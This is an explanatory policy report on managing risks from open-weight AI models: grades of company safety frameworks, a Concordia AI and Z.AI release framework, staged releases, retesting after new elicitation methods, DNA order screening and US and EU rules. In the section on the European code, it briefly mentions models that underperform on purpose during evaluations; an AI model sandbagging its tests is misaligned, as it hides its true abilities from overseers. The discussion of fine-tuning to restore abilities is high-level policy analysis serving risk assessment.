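In a December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The reviewers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was how the company allows for capability gains after the original training, including those from better prompting, fine-tuning and tools. A company could earn credit by describing how its tests account for these gains, or by stating the size of its safety margin and justifying it from the pace of earlier progress.

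The table shows the grades on that criterion and two related ones, as percentages.

| Company | Matches attackers' elicitation effort | Allows for later gains | Retests regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Meta | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Amazon | 25 | 0 | 0 |
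| Naver | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Magic | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No company scored more than 50% on allowing for later gains, and seven scored 10% or less. Microsoft earned its 50% by promising to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's policy took account of widely accessible enhancements. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

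These grades are for written promises. OpenAI got 0% for regular retesting and 25% for later gains, yet it had carried out the most thorough worst-case test any developer has published. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the review period closed.

Developers may have a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The state could enforce a commitment to a specific margin much more easily than a promise to consider later gains "as appropriate".

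The review also contains little about the companies that publish the strongest open weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, had signed the commitments but had not yet published a framework.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Z.AI has since helped to write guidance for the whole field. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI issued a framework by Tse and colleagues that adapts an existing set of rules for frontier models to cases where the developer gives up control. Its main change is that an open-weight model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't rely on identity checks, monitoring or filters.

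In the invented example, a developer might allow a hosted model to score 50 but stop an open-weight release at 35. The framework asks developers to make an overall judgement about the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the model can do and how well society could cope, but it gives no formula for the difference between the two limits. Two careful developers could therefore reach quite different answers, and a careless one has a lot of discretion.

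The framework also tells developers to retest the affected parts after a material change in the training data, the later training, the model's design, its tools or the way they release it. A new elicitation method can make an old result wrong even if the developer changes none of these, so the list should include new methods too. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically as abilities improve with each release, which would partly address this problem for future models.

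Another weakness is that the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best hosted ones. Models that exceed them get the most intensive tests and outside audits, while models well below them get a simplified evaluation. This saves work on thousands of harmless models, but a model with a large latent ability would look weaker than it is and so could get only the simplified evaluation. A short fine-tuning test for every large release would reduce the problem.

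Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing releases only with each other can also hide a growing danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical biological know-how. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

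### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and staged release

Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave defenders a head start, but the published weights still had the strong hacking abilities that Anthropic's researchers later reported.

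According to The Next Web in October 2026, Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

Removing the cyberattack material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and might matter more for the hardest attacks. But filtering is less effective against hacking than in biology, because a model's ordinary coding ability also helps it attack programs. Others could also put the material back through fine-tuning, so a cautious developer wouldn't count the full 9.5-point increase towards its safety margin.

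Moonshot released the model on 23 October and the weights on 4 November. Each stage before the weights are released gives a developer another chance to stop, but twelve days is only long enough to find fairly obvious problems. In the invented example, a developer would need to keep the model hosted for about a year to see whether new methods add 8 points. By then, competitors' open-weight models would probably have overtaken it. Staged release is therefore a good way to catch mistakes in the original test, but developers can learn little from it about future methods.

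### Retesting when a new method appears

When a university group publishes a promising elicitation method, nobody is responsible for checking which released models it affects. Developers may test their own current models, but they have less reason to return to old ones they can't withdraw. Hosting sites have the files but struggle to identify even the models that break their existing rules. Casper and colleagues point to the number of models, their different designs and the steady arrival of new ones. Tests that involve altering the model are especially expensive at that scale.

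A watcher wouldn't have to test every model, because most of the thousands online are altered or compressed copies of a much smaller number of originals. Researchers have developed ways to trace a copy to its original. Suppose a public institute keeps a list of the 20 most capable originals. If trying a new method on one model for one dangerous ability costs $500, testing for three abilities on all 20 would cost $30,000. Testing the largest models could cost much more, but the total would still be modest for a government.

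The British AISI and the American CAISI are the obvious candidates to watch for new methods, since they already test open-weight models together. They would need a rule for deciding which published methods to test. They could test a method if it beats ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task at the same cost, or matches it at a tenth of the cost. If they waited for someone to demonstrate a dangerous ability, they would usually be too late.

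A bad result would be useful even though no one can recall the weights. Hosting sites could stop offering the model, which would at least inconvenience casual users. Other developers could hold back similar models they were about to publish, and governments could prioritise the defences that the newly exposed ability threatens. The institute would have to be careful about what it announces, since a public ranking of methods and vulnerable models would help attackers too.

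### Screening DNA orders and other outside defences

Some defences, mainly the screening of DNA orders, work regardless of which model or method an attacker has used. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Someone who designs a dangerous virus with a model's help may still need a supplier to make the DNA.

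The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government's standards institute, NIST, will write the standards and test the screening software with simulated attacks.

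The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Without this rule, a laboratory could avoid the suppliers' checks by making the sequence itself. An institution that breaks the rules faces much the same loss of funding as it would under the July policy on high-risk biology.

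The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and the suppliers that screen handle 80% of the market. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be caught. Partial coverage is therefore much weaker against a determined attacker than against a buyer who chooses at random. Suppliers that don't screen can also charge less.

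NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers. It also wants NIST to check whether screening software recognises sequences that AI has redesigned, because the 2025 study by Microsoft and its partners showed that some could get through. Even with such a law, American rules would have limited effect on a foreign supplier selling to a foreign buyer. The current policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration could revise it.

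The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) made society's resilience to AI misuse a separate research priority because the growth in incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. It calls for screening of DNA orders worldwide. For hacking, it recommends defensive tools and faster repair of vulnerable software. An attacker who needs DNA may have to go through a supplier, but hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, so these defences depend on millions of organisations installing updates promptly.

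### The American bills and the European code

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would turn some of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a shared plan in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations of advanced models and the government can block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

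None of the three seems to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. The regulator's rules would presumably do that later, which is sensible in one way, because methods change faster than Congress can amend a law. But "evaluation" could then mean a few prompts or a million-dollar fine-tuning test, depending on who writes the rules. The SAFE AI Act would let the government order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the model in the earlier example took to become dangerous.

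The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how such a law could miss some relevant models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training the largest Evo 2 model took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or about a fiftieth of the threshold. The regulator could raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

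Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed continuing assessment by an independent verifier. Moonshot and Z.AI would almost certainly have fallen short of those figures. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. A suspension could have stopped a planned open-weight release, but it would have done little about weights people had already downloaded.

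The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The scope of the audits will matter more than the deadline.

The European code of practice is more specific about elicitation. Providers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow it to show that they have met the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. That duty also applies to models with open weights. The code asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, match what realistic misusers could achieve, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. Their safety margin should allow for improvements after the assessment and for anything testers may have missed.

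The code also expects companies to update their safety reports when advances in testing cast doubt on an earlier assessment, and a new elicitation method could well count as such an advance. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring companies to retest a model when a new method appears. For an open-weight model, though, the update may only record a problem that the developer can no longer fix.

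The code still gives companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Companies' methods, comparisons and reports differ so much that regulators struggle to compare the results. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with dangerous biology, and a specified response for each level of ability. This would make it easier to see whether a company had left any margin.

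### Blocked releases, foreign developers and old weights

If new methods add 8 points a year, a three-year margin means blocking every open-weight model that scores between 26 and 50, many of which might never have become dangerous. Businesses and hospitals could not adapt these models, and safety researchers could not study them, including in the elicitation research that would show whether the margin was too wide.

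Developers can avoid much of this in biology by filtering out the hazardous material, and managed access could serve some of the researchers who need a model that knows it. For hacking, the Kimi K3.1 Pro results suggest that a developer can't lower a model's hacking score very far without making it worse at programming. A strict margin for hacking would rule out most strong open-weight models, and would come after comparable models were already in circulation.

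Developers abroad may also ignore the rules. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so strict American rules could hold back American developers without affecting the most capable ones. European law applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, but a regulator would struggle to stop people from downloading a free file hosted elsewhere.

The small number of developers lowers the risk. If each of 12 companies independently had a 1% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 11%. If each of 400 research groups had the same chance of publishing a dangerous method, the figure would be 98%. The true chance for some companies is probably far above 1%, given how quickly they release models and how much they gain from being first. Still, a dozen companies could negotiate a common margin, and Z.AI's part in the November framework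 suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the principle. The evidence would be stronger if Z.AI announced the level of ability at which it would withhold its next model.

Rules on releasing models cannot affect weights that people already have. If someone finds a cheap way to restore a dangerous ability in one of those models, keeping the method private could delay its misuse, but a wider safety margin for the next model would make no difference. A DNA supplier that screens its orders could still stop an attacker who uses the old weights.
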